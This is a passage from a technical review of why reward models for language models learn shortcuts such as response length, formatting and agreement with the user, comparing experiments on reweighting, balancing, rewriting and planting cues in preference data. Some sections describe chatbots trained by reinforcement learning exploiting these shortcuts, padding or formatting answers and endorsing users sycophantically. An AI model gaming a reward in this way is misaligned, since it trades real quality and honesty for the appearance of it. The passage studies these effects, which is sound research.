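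The exact form of early drift assumes gradient descent, but developers often use Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. In the two-weight example, Adam's first step would change the weights on length and the quality cue by the same amount. Real cues are spread over many parameters, so Adam equalises them less exactly. Im and Li still saw faster learning of the favoured personas with AdamW, a variant of Adam. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam resists simplicity bias better than gradient descent in small two-layer networks, where Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one and gradient descent learned a straight one. Early drift may therefore be weaker in typical reward models than the table suggests.

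Indirect evidence also suggests that language models kept close to their starting point rely more on length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the implicit reward in direct preference optimization followed length more strongly in smaller models and, at every model size, when the training settings allowed less movement away from the starting model. Early drift predicts the second result if a tight limit on movement acts like a short training run. The paper's hypothesis that a model with limited capacity falls back on simpler features fits both results.

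### Pairs that are far apart get larger updates

So far, every cue has had the same size wherever it appears. In a real hidden state, some pairs of responses are much further apart than others, and *When Distance Distracts*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines what this does to training. It starts from the gradient for a single pair, which it bounds by

$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert \le \bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)\; k\,\lVert h^+ - h^-\rVert .$$

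The size of the update from a pair depends on the product of the residual weight, the representation distance (the distance between the two hidden states), and a constant $k$ set by the head's weights and the smoothness of the network. For the head alone, the update size equals this product with $k=1$. Two pairs that the model misranks equally badly can therefore cause updates of very different sizes if their representation distances differ.

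For the layers below the head, the formula gives only an upper limit, and it assumes that responses with similar hidden states also react similarly to changes in the parameters. The paper therefore tests the formula empirically. Among pairs with nearly the same margin, the gradient grew steadily with distance. The correlation between the distance and the size of the margin's full gradient was 0.93 for the language model gemma-2b-it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of reward training and 0.93 later.

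RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, has four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients. In one such pair, two Go functions for finding a number's largest prime factor differ by a single character, which makes one of them wrong. A typical Safety pair contains a refusal and an answer to a harmful question, and their hidden states are far apart.

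The proposed remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\tilde w = \frac{\bar d}{\lVert h^+ - h^-\rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar d$ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Close pairs then count for more and distant pairs for less. The researchers fine-tuned both language models with the ordinary loss and with NormBT, for one epoch on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. Unified-Feedback is a large mixture of preference data, and Skywork is a smaller collection that its creators curated for quality. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, before and after the change.

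| Language model and training data | Reasoning | Chat-Hard | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 → 80.7 | 40.4 → 39.8 | 72.3 → 73.6 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 → 76.9 | 49.9 → 49.8 | 75.2 → 77.0 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.5 → 80.7 | 73.4 → 73.5 | 78.6 → 80.1 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.1 → 74.6 | 78.3 → 78.7 | 80.3 → 81.5 |

The gain on Reasoning averaged about five points. When the researchers trained Gemma with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs, the gain was also present, at 5.2 points with an uncertainty of 2.1. The extra correct answers were concentrated among close pairs, as the theory predicts. However, the gain depends heavily on the details of the remedy. Removing the running average lowered accuracy on Reasoning to 65.0%, and measuring distance by the angle between the hidden states gave no gain.

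Chat-Hard is the more relevant category for shortcuts because it includes pairs in which the worse response is superficially attractive. NormBT changed accuracy on Chat-Hard by less than one point in all four settings, while replacing the Unified-Feedback training data with Skywork raised it by about 30 points. If reward models fail on such pairs because distant pairs dominate training, NormBT should have helped, so the content of the data looks far more important here.

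The researchers also used their Gemma reward models to pick the best of up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The responses that NormBT picked got higher scores from a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgment. But that larger model was trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may have learned any preference for length in those data, and the test could not expose that preference.

### Whether distance means length

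*When Distance Distracts* reports no measurements of response length, so any connection between representation distance and length bias is an inference, though a plausible one. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the hidden state that separates padded answers from concise ones, so a difference in length should add to the distance between two responses. Pairs with large length gaps would then have an outsized influence on training.

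A small example shows what NormBT would do in that case. In half the pairs, the responses differ only in length, by 4 units, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. In the other half, they differ only in quality, by 1 unit, and the better one wins 80% of the time. Averaged over all pairs, the winning response exceeds the losing one by 0.4 in length and 0.3 in quality, so length grows faster at first. NormBT divides each pair's difference by the distance between its two responses, which reduces the length average to 0.1 and leaves quality at 0.3, so quality then grows three times as fast as length.

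But distance also grows with real differences in quality, so normalisation can reduce the weight of pairs that show them. In the earlier example with the 5% cue, length contributes 1 unit to the distance in every pair, and the quality cue adds another unit at a right angle in the few pairs that contain it. Those pairs are therefore further apart than the rest (1.41 units instead of 1), and NormBT gives them less weight. Length would start growing 3.5 times as fast as the quality cue, instead of 2.5 times. In the Safety example, the refusal is also far from the harmful answer because of a real difference in quality. With Llama trained on Skywork, NormBT lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on Safety and by 2.2 on Chat.

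The weight of distant pairs is also not a mistake in the loss. If the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model that is linear in the hidden state, the ordinary loss and NormBT have the same minimum on unlimited data, because a weight that depends only on the distance between two responses does not change which scores best predict the label. The ordinary loss also gives the most precise estimate from a given number of pairs. NormBT can therefore help in two ways, by speeding up the learning of fine distinctions in a short run or by changing the compromise a model makes when it cannot fit all the pairs at once.

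A small distance can also mean that a pair contains little information. *When Distance Distracts* acknowledges that near-duplicate responses with arbitrary labels are also close together, and that they should get small updates. The researchers removed pairs with identical ratings and expect most of the remaining close pairs to be hard but meaningful. On noisier data, NormBT would amplify the noise.

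The experiment still lacks a control for length. A researcher could train one reward model with weights based on distance and another with weights based only on the difference in word count, using the same spread of weights, then test both on padded answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a control of this kind for a different reweighting method, which tended to give less weight to pairs with a longer chosen response (a correlation of −0.23). Weights calculated from word counts alone, on the same overall scale, also raised accuracy on hard test pairs. Reducing the average length advantage of the chosen responses directly reduces the early drift towards length, but it also changes the optimum, so this result fits the statistical account equally well.

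## Does the model learn quality once length stops predicting the label?

If an experimenter selects the training pairs so that the longer response wins exactly half the time, length no longer predicts the label. The explanations differ on what a reward model will learn instead.

Gradient starvation implies that the model learns quality better once length stops predicting the label, because length can no longer shrink the residual weights. But if length is the only cue that starves quality, the improvement should be barely detectable. By the earlier calculation, learning length reduces the early gradient on quality by at most 7%, so balancing length cannot restore more than that. A large improvement would mean that starvation is much stronger than the calculation suggests.

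Simplicity bias implies that the model will learn the next easiest cue that predicts the label. That cue could be a core feature, as when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature and their networks learned the slabs, or another shortcut, such as formatting.

Under the statistical account, length supplied information that the rest of the model could not, so accuracy should fall to whatever the readable part of quality supports. The account also predicts how the scores will relate to length. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the average gradient on the length weight is zero:

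$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-\sigma(m))\,\Delta_s\bigr] = 0,$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Balancing makes the average of $\Delta_s$ zero, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)\,\Delta_s] = 0$. On the balanced pairs, the model's probabilities are then uncorrelated with the difference in length, however badly the model reads quality. Early drift leads to much the same prediction, because length has no average lead and therefore gets no initial push.

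### Balancing the pairs by length

Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if pairs in which the chosen response was 20 tokens longer outnumbered those in which it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded pairs of the more common kind until the numbers matched. Given how often the longer response was chosen in each dataset, this meant discarding at least 11% of the pairs in WebGPT, 19% in Stack and 26% in RLCD. They stopped training when accuracy on the evaluation pairs stopped rising, usually after one or two passes through the data, although some of the models trained on altered data took longer.

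The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, then the correlation between the scores and length. The last two rows cover other changes to the training data, which the next part describes.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
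| Confidence truncation | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on every dataset. On WebGPT, the balanced model did worse than the rule "pick the longer response". Its accuracy of 52.6% on about 1,600 evaluation pairs is only two standard errors above guessing.

Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because every model was tested on the same evaluation pairs, in which the longer response was presumably still preferred more often. If length and everything else the model uses are treated as two independent, normally distributed cues, a model that lost only length would score about 60% on WebGPT, 68% on Stack and 78% on RLCD. The balanced models scored 5 to 7 points lower than that.

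The smaller training sets probably explain part of the shortfall, but the comparison does not include a model trained on an equally small random sample, which would show how much. Balancing also removes pairs whose labels are more informative than average. If the longer response wins 60 of 100 pairs, and the better response wins 48 of those 60 and 24 of the other 40, the label agrees with quality in 72% of pairs. Discarding 20 of the 60 at random leaves agreement in 56 of 80 pairs, or 70%. Neither effect looks big enough to explain the shortfall on WebGPT, where balancing removed relatively few pairs.

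Quality learning therefore shows no sign of recovering. This rules out any strong form of starvation by length, but not the mild form that the calculation allows. The drop is in the direction that the statistical account predicts, but it is larger than that account requires. Accuracy on pairs of equal length would have been a fairer measure, because length cannot help any model on those pairs.

The length correlations on WebGPT and Stack were also close to the predicted zero. They are slightly negative, which correlation leakage could explain. In the earlier example, where quality and length had a correlation of 0.5 and chosen responses were on average better but not longer than rejected ones, the best weight on length was negative. That weight exactly offsets the tendency of better responses to be longer, but only on the training pairs. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation on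 newly generated responses. If quality and length had a correlation of only 0.4 among those, the score would have a correlation of −0.11 with length.

RLCD is the exception, since its correlation barely changed. Balancing was coarser on RLCD because its responses average only 45 tokens, compared with 169 on WebGPT and 236 on Stack, so a 10-token step can hide a real difference in length. The prediction of zero correlation also applies only to the balanced pairs. Among generated responses, a score that tracks content can still rise with length if longer responses contain more of that content. Or the model may have switched to another easy cue that usually comes with length, such as the number of points a response makes, as simplicity bias predicts. Singhal and colleagues did not measure other cues in the balanced models, so the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

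Results from chatbots trained against the balanced reward models are more favourable on Stack. Training against the original reward model lengthened the average answer from 203 to 257 tokens, while training against the balanced one shortened it to 148. The simulated human judges still preferred the balanced chatbot in 57% of comparisons. Those judges are language models that may favour long answers, so the result is probably not an artifact of length. The balanced reward model must have learned something about quality, but not necessarily more than the original, because removing length from a score helps a chatbot even if the rest of the score stays the same. On RLCD, the balanced chatbot won only 44% of comparisons.

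### Random pairing and confidence truncation

Random pairing adds new pairs to the data. Singhal and colleagues made each new pair from a prompt and its rejected response, which they relabelled as chosen. For the new rejected response, they used the chosen response to another prompt, picked at random. They added one new pair for every four original pairs. The new pairs teach the model to prefer a poor answer to the right question over a good answer to a different one.

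Length correlations fell by between a third and a half, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Singhal and colleagues point out that the method does not target length. It does, however, reduce the length cue. If chosen responses are longer than rejected ones by $\mu_s$ tokens on average, the response labelled as chosen in the new pairs is shorter by $\mu_s$ on average. With a quarter as many new pairs, the average lead in length becomes

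$$\frac{1-0.25}{1+0.25}\,\mu_s = 0.6\,\mu_s.$$

A 40% reduction in the average lead should weaken both the early drift towards length and the weight on length at the optimum, so the fall in correlation fits both accounts. The unchanged accuracy is harder to explain with a purely statistical account, in which the original models' reliance on length was useful, and suggests that they relied on length more than they needed to. This evidence is modest, because accuracy changes little when weights are near their best values, and the one-point gain on WebGPT is within sampling error.

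Confidence truncation tests whether a small set of easy pairs spoils the training. Singhal and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, recorded its average margin on each training pair, and then trained a new model on about half of the pairs, which they describe as the low-confidence ones. (Their selection formula does not match this description, so it is unclear whether pairs that the first model confidently misranked were kept.) The new model's length correlation fell a lot on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, by more than 10 points on Stack. If easy pairs had been preventing the model from learning the rest, removing them should have raised accuracy. But halving the data also lowers accuracy, and again there is no model trained on a random half for comparison.

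In another variant, they removed the pairs with middling margins and trained on the rest. The new model's margins had the same overall pattern as before, which they take as a sign that the remaining pairs themselves tend to teach the length correlation. When they removed RLCD's easiest pairs instead, its margins clustered around zero, as WebGPT's do.

### What the margins during training rule out

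To find the source of the length bias, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes and averaged each pair's margin over the last four. Most margins were close to zero and changed little between passes. When they grouped the pairs by average margin, length agreement rose almost in proportion to the margin. The longer response was usually the preferred one in pairs the model ranked correctly by a large margin, and nearly always the rejected one in pairs it ranked wrongly by a large margin.

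A pair with a margin of zero has a residual weight of 0.5, the same as before training. Literal gradient starvation therefore did not affect these pairs, which were the majority. On WebGPT the margins were also roughly symmetric around zero, and any distribution symmetric around zero has an average residual weight of exactly 0.5, regardless of spread. WebGPT therefore shows the least sign of starvation, even though its reward model follows length most closely. The margins on Stack and RLCD lean positive, so some starvation is possible there, which is consistent with the limits calculated earlier from held-out accuracy.

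These pairs still produced full-strength gradients for five passes, but the model did not learn to rank them. Their gradients probably point in many directions and cancel. The labels may be partly random, or the network may be unable to detect the property that decided them, as in the statistical account. Under a simplicity-bias account, that property is learnable but too hard to learn in so short a run. Margins near zero are compatible with all of these explanations.

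The same data weaken the argument that memorisation makes a weak cue starve the others. That argument requires the network to memorise the pairs in which the shorter response won, but after several passes the model still confidently misranked many of them.

The relation between margin and length agreement is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks, because a model that scored by length alone would show 100% length agreement among pairs with positive margins and 0% among those with negative ones, whether it had learned that rule through simplicity bias or because the data justified it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the few easy pairs may have a disproportionate effect on training. This is unlikely late in training, because the pairs that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin then have small residual weights. Easy pairs could dominate in the first steps, before the model has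 learned them, especially if their responses are far apart in the hidden state.

### Training on rewritten pairs of equal length

An experimenter can also write new pairs in which length doesn't predict the label, instead of discarding pairs. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, took 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer response had won and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the responses. Some rewrites kept the meaning of a response but matched the length of the other response in the pair. Others kept the length but changed the content, for instance by removing details.

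Kim and colleagues first used the rewrites to diagnose length bias. They counted a reward model's original preference as length bias if matching the lengths reversed it in more than half of the rewritten comparisons, which happened for 47% of the pairs. They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model on about 412,000 of the new pairs and tested it on RewardBench and on pairs from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) in which people preferred a clearly shorter response.

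| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, shorter response preferred | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |

Every figure in the last column is close to 50%, which is what guessing between two responses would give, although Kim and colleagues emphasise the doubling in the first row and the more even performance across categories. The original model seems to have mostly followed length, which would help on Chat and hurt on Safety, where a short refusal is often right. The fine-tuned model had lost that rule, and the benchmark gives almost no evidence that it had gained another. A strong form of starvation predicts that it would have gained one. Simplicity bias explains the result little better, since any easy cue that replaced length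 should have pushed some category well away from 50%.

The labels limit this conclusion, because those for the length-matched pairs are a reward model's own preferences reversed and may contain little information about quality. The chatbots also did better than the benchmark scores would suggest. Kim and colleagues compared them with a reference model and corrected for answer length. The win rate was 19% after training against the original reward model and 37% after training against the new one, with answers about 45% shorter. Brevity alone does not explain the gain, because a chatbot trained against an Odin reward model gave even shorter answers and won only 12%. The new reward model must have contained useful information that RewardBench did not detect.

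### Training on the first half of each response

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut the end off both responses in every pair and trained reward models on what was left. They started from the language model gemma-2b-it, used three preference datasets, and tested on RewardBench.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
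| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |

Training on half of each response matched or nearly matched training on the full data, and on RLHFlow it was six points better. Most of that gain came from the Reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. On Skywork, Reasoning also improved, but Chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%. Because accuracy within one category can change this much and the results have no error bars, any single comparison is unreliable.

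The experiment is a poor test of the length cue because cutting both responses to the same percentage leaves the longer one longer, so length predicts the label as well as it did before. Qi and colleagues also did not measure how closely the scores tracked length. Keeping the same number of tokens from each response, say the first 50, would remove the cue from almost every pair.

Their results suggest that the reward models learned to judge quality mostly from features visible early in a response, such as tone, format or the choice of approach. The second half of a response usually contains the end of the argument and often the final answer, so a model that learned to check these should perform worse when they are removed from the training data. The models performed only slightly worse. Simplicity bias predicts this, but so does the statistical account if a model with 2 billion parameters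 cannot check the final answer anyway.

### What replaced length when length cost reward

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a published reward model, which they left unchanged. To penalize length, they subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds for each value.

Between the lowest and the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The chatbot's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and became a worse indicator of whether they were right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Reinforcement learning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution,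 meaning that suppressing one shortcut shifts the chatbot to a correlated one. They connect it to earlier findings that image classifiers switch to another cue when one is removed.

The resemblance to simplicity bias is looser than it sounds, because the reward model did not learn anything new in this experiment. An example that Lamparth and colleagues use in a proof makes the difference clear. Suppose that the features of the starting chatbot's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and that a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the chatbot near its starting point. Lowering the reward for length by $\lambda$ per unit then changes the average confidence by

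$$-\frac{\lambda\,\Sigma_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta}.$$

If shorter answers tend to sound more confident, perhaps because hedging takes words, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and confidence rises as answers get shorter. The formula does not include the reward model's weight on confidence, so confidence would rise by the same amount even if the reward model ignored it. A side effect of shortening the answers can therefore look like a move to the next best cue. Shorter answers may also lower TriviaQA accuracy directly, by leaving less room to work out a fact before stating it.

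Data on sycophancy provide a partial test of this interpretation. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who described a personal conflict, answers that endorsed the person were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty should therefore also increase endorsement, but the researchers found no significant change in how often the chatbot gave in to users. They measured endorsement and giving in differently, so the lack of change is weak evidence.

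Lamparth and colleagues also found that the choice of measure can hide the effect of a length correction. They re-tested a published method that adjusts a finished reward model's scores for length. Across all prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the correlation became negative for all four of the strongest reward models, and for three of them its absolute value increased. Only the within-prompt correlation matters when a system picks the best of several answers. Singhal and colleagues computed within-prompt correlations, so their figures for the balanced models avoid this problem, but they cover only length. Testing whether another cue replaces length during reward training would require measuring the within-prompt correlations of score with confidence, formatting and sycophancy before and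 after balancing.

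## Do results from small networks hold for fine-tuned language models?

Most of the direct evidence for simplicity bias and gradient starvation comes from networks that researchers trained from scratch on data they designed. Reward models differ from those networks in four ways, some of which make the results more likely to apply and others less likely.

| | Classic experiments | Reward models | Likely effect on reliance on length |
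|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A pretrained language model | Depends on what pretraining has made easy to extract |
| How often the shortcut agrees with the label | Mostly 85–100% | 56–63% for length | Weaker |
| Labels | Correct, or flipped at a rate the researchers chose | Disputed among annotators | Less starvation, but hard features need more data |
| Duration of training | Usually until the loss stops falling | One pass or a few | Stronger, unless memorisation is the cause |

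There is some evidence that a weak cue causes less trouble. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks that had already learned an easy and a hard feature. The researchers trained new classifiers on these networks' internal representations and varied how well the features predicted the label. The classifiers relied on both features equally when the features were weakly predictive, and increasingly on the easy one as the features became more predictive. This agrees with the residual-weight calculation, in which a cue as weak as length hardly reduces the training signal for quality. In a language model, the bias could appear at a different level of predictivity.

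Disputed labels keep margins small and residual weights high, which limits gradient starvation, but they also make every feature harder to detect. If a third of the pairs are mislabelled at random, training needs about nine times as many pairs to tell a feature from chance, because every average lead shrinks to a third. Length is still detectable despite the noise, since its 55.7% agreement on WebGPT's 19,600 pairs is 16 standard errors above chance, but a quality feature that the network still has to build may be too weak to detect.

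A short training run favours whatever the network learns first. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the correct feature emerged well after the shortcut, so a network stopped early would not have learned it. However, a single pass over the training data rules out shortcut learning through memorisation, which Bayat and colleagues described.

### What pretraining makes easy to extract

In a network with random weights, a feature's availability depends on the architecture and on how strongly the input shows the feature. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features predict the label, training mainly strengthens the one that is easiest to decode from the untrained network, sometimes at the expense of a more predictive one. Fine-tuning starts from a network already trained on a lot of text, so a feature is available to a reward model if it is easy to decode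 from the pretrained representation, even if a network trained from scratch could never learn it from 20,000 preference pairs.

Pretraining can change which feature a model relies on. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested this by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on sentences whose labels fitted a linguistic rule and a surface rule equally well. RoBERTa preferred the linguistic rule only after pretraining on a large amount of data.

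Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two quantities predict whether a fine-tuned model will use a feature. These are the feature's extractability, which is how easily a small classifier (a probe) can decode it from the pretrained representation, and the evidence in the fine-tuning data that separates it from competing features. They found that fine-tuned models tend to rely on the more extractable feature even if it predicts the label less well.

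Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested both ideas on GPT-2, a small language model. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for continuing film reviews positively if the prompt contained a target feature and negatively otherwise. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. They measured a feature's extractability by the number of bits needed to transmit its labels together with a probe that predicts them. Fewer bits mean the feature is more extractable.

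When the target and spurious features always appeared together in training, GPT-2 did better on test prompts where they conflicted the more extractable the target was relative to the spurious feature. Adding training prompts with only the spurious feature taught the model to ignore it, but harder targets required more of them. The easiest targets needed none, while for three harder ones these prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training set. For most of the hard targets, the model still failed on prompts that contained only the target feature, so it had unlearned the shortcut without learning the right rule. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' reward model lost its preference for length but improved little on RewardBench.

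By this measure, preference data contain plenty of evidence against length, since the shorter response wins 44% of WebGPT pairs. A reward model should then rely on length instead of the target only if the target is about as hard as the last of the three, a task based on counting whitespace. But every counterexample in Cruz and colleagues' data was correctly labelled, whereas annotators may have mislabelled some of the WebGPT pairs in which the shorter response wins. Cruz and colleagues also tested one pair of features at a time, on a model that writes text instead of scoring it.

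Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive how this works in a network simple enough to solve exactly. In a diagonal linear network, the weight on each input feature is the product of a hidden weight and an output weight (with separate pathways for positive and negative weights). The researchers pretrain the network on one task, reset the output weights to a size $\gamma$, and train on a second task until it fits the data perfectly. Of all the solutions that fit, the network ends up at the one with the lowest total cost. For a small weight $z_d$ on feature $d$, their cost function reduces to about

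$$\frac{z_d^2}{2\sqrt{k_d}}, \qquad \sqrt{k_d} = 2c(1+\lambda)\Bigl(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_d/c)^2}\Bigr)+\gamma^2,$$

where $\beta_d$ is the feature's weight after pretraining, $c$ the overall scale of the initial weights and $\lambda$ the relative scale of the two layers. A feature that mattered in pretraining is cheaper to use. With $c=1$, $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=0$, a feature with a pretraining weight of 10 costs about 5.5 times less than one that pretraining left unused. With $\gamma=10$, the unused feature costs only 17% more.

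The size of a reward model's new head could affect how much its pretrained features matter, but nobody appears to have tested this. Anguita and colleagues tested how initialisation affects image networks and transformers that do modular arithmetic. Their theory assumes squared error and a perfect fit, and neither applies to reward training. Pretraining probably also makes length easy to use, because a language model has to predict where a text ends. Whether pretraining helps a reward model learn quality more than length depends on the model and on the kind of quality.

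### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Planting a cue in the training data lets experimenters know exactly how often it agrees with the label. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. In some datasets, either 10% or 90% of the examples had an irrelevant word or date in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one. In others, the answers came from a narrow range, such as arithmetic problems whose solutions all lay between 1 and 5. The researchers trained the models to imitate good answers, with DPO or with a related method, then tested them on a wider range of questions.

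Raising the share of training examples with the shortcut from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy in only some cases. Accuracy fell sharply when the chosen reply to a question about a document was always "no answer". On arithmetic, accuracy with the two preference-based methods changed little and sometimes rose. A network trained from scratch would probably have done worse with such a reliable shortcut. Llama models could already do much of this arithmetic, so the core feature may have been available from the start.

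But the test could have missed a shortcut that the models learned. A model that puts the word "number" into every solution can still calculate correctly, so accuracy would not reveal the shortcut. Shuieh and colleagues also compared only 10% with 90%, and a planted cue may already have had most of its effect at 10%.

An experiment on reward models makes that plausible. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs of responses that differed only in that the chosen one had the formatting, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B for one pass over the data. The table shows how often the model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs that differed only in formatting, where an unbiased model would prefer it 50% of the time.

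| Share of planted pairs | Bold text preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 of them. That was enough to produce a clear preference for lists. In the earlier two-cue example, a cue that appeared in 5% of pairs took about 100 steps to catch up with length. A pretrained model can evidently learn a much rarer cue in a single pass if it is easy to extract.

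The result is weaker evidence of errors in training than it seems. The planted pairs are equally good responses that differ only in a shortcut, and their labels always favour the formatting, so the best predictor for these data would also prefer the formatted response in every test pair. The win rate also does not measure how large the preference is. When two responses are otherwise identical, even a tiny positive weight on bold text decides the comparison, so an 88% win rate does not mean that bold text would outweigh a factual error. A small weight can still do damage in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot can add formatting more easily than it can improve its content. When Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots against a reward model with both planted biases, reinforcement learning and repeated rounds of DPO amplified the formatting more than a single round of DPO did.

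The reward model preferred bold text 57.5% of the time without any planted pairs, which is only two standard errors above 50%. If the preference is real, it may come from the starting model, which already used bold text and lists heavily in its own answers. Pretraining would then influence the direction of a bias as well as how easily it is learned. Zhang and colleagues also found that bold text tended to dominate when they planted both patterns in equal amounts, so they planted twice as many list pairs to compensate. This resembles Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour the more available of two equally predictive features. However, lists had the larger effect at the smallest planted share, so neither pattern is clearly easier to learn.

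### Reward models that penalise verbosity

The experimenter chose the direction of the planted cues, but the direction of the length cue varies between published reward models. The table shows the share of questions in Fein and colleagues' arithmetic test on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. The last column is for padded answers after the researchers removed the length direction from the hidden state.

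| Reward model | Concise answer | Padded answer | Padded answer, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

All four newer models penalise padding, and the AllenAI model loses 25 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that curating training data against verbosity can create the opposite bias.

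These results refute the claim that length must dominate the score because it is easy to learn, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that an easy feature will influence the score in whichever direction the data favour. A linear classifier could separate padded from concise answers almost perfectly using the hidden states of the four newer models. It was less accurate for DeBERTa, ranking a padded answer above a concise one 84% of the time. DeBERTa therefore rewarded padding most even though length was hardest to detect in its hidden states. Its inability to recognise correct answers explains this behaviour better, as the statistical account would predict.

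Padding is only one way to make a response longer, however. A language model wrote the padded versions under instructions to keep the same answer, and it may have added mistakes or clumsy explanations that a good reward model should penalise. Removing the direction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models, but the direction could also encode other traces of the rewriting. On RewardBench 2, a more recent test set, the scores of all five models rose with length, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61 when responses to different prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same open-ended prompt, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.17. A model can therefore penalise a padded arithmetic answer and still slightly favour longer responses elsewhere.

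The three Skywork models were trained with the same pipeline on different language models, so comparing them roughly tests the statistical account's prediction that more capable models rely less on length. On RewardBench 2, the correlation with length was 0.47 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.30 for the larger one, as predicted. But padding reduced accuracy more for the larger model, by 14 points compared with 12 for the smaller one.

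Simplicity bias may also explain sycophancy, which removing one direction did not fix. Fein and colleagues tested questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. A linear classifier had trouble telling agreement with a correct user from agreement with an incorrect one. Perhaps agreement with the user is a simple cue and the user's correctness is a harder one. If so, removing the cue would also remove useful information, since agreeing is often correct.

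### Reward models trained from different random seeds

A shortcut caused by chance differences in initialisation or data order should vary between training runs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5, then fine-tuned each copy five times, using different random seeds at both stages. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. On a summarisation task, the largest T5 models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

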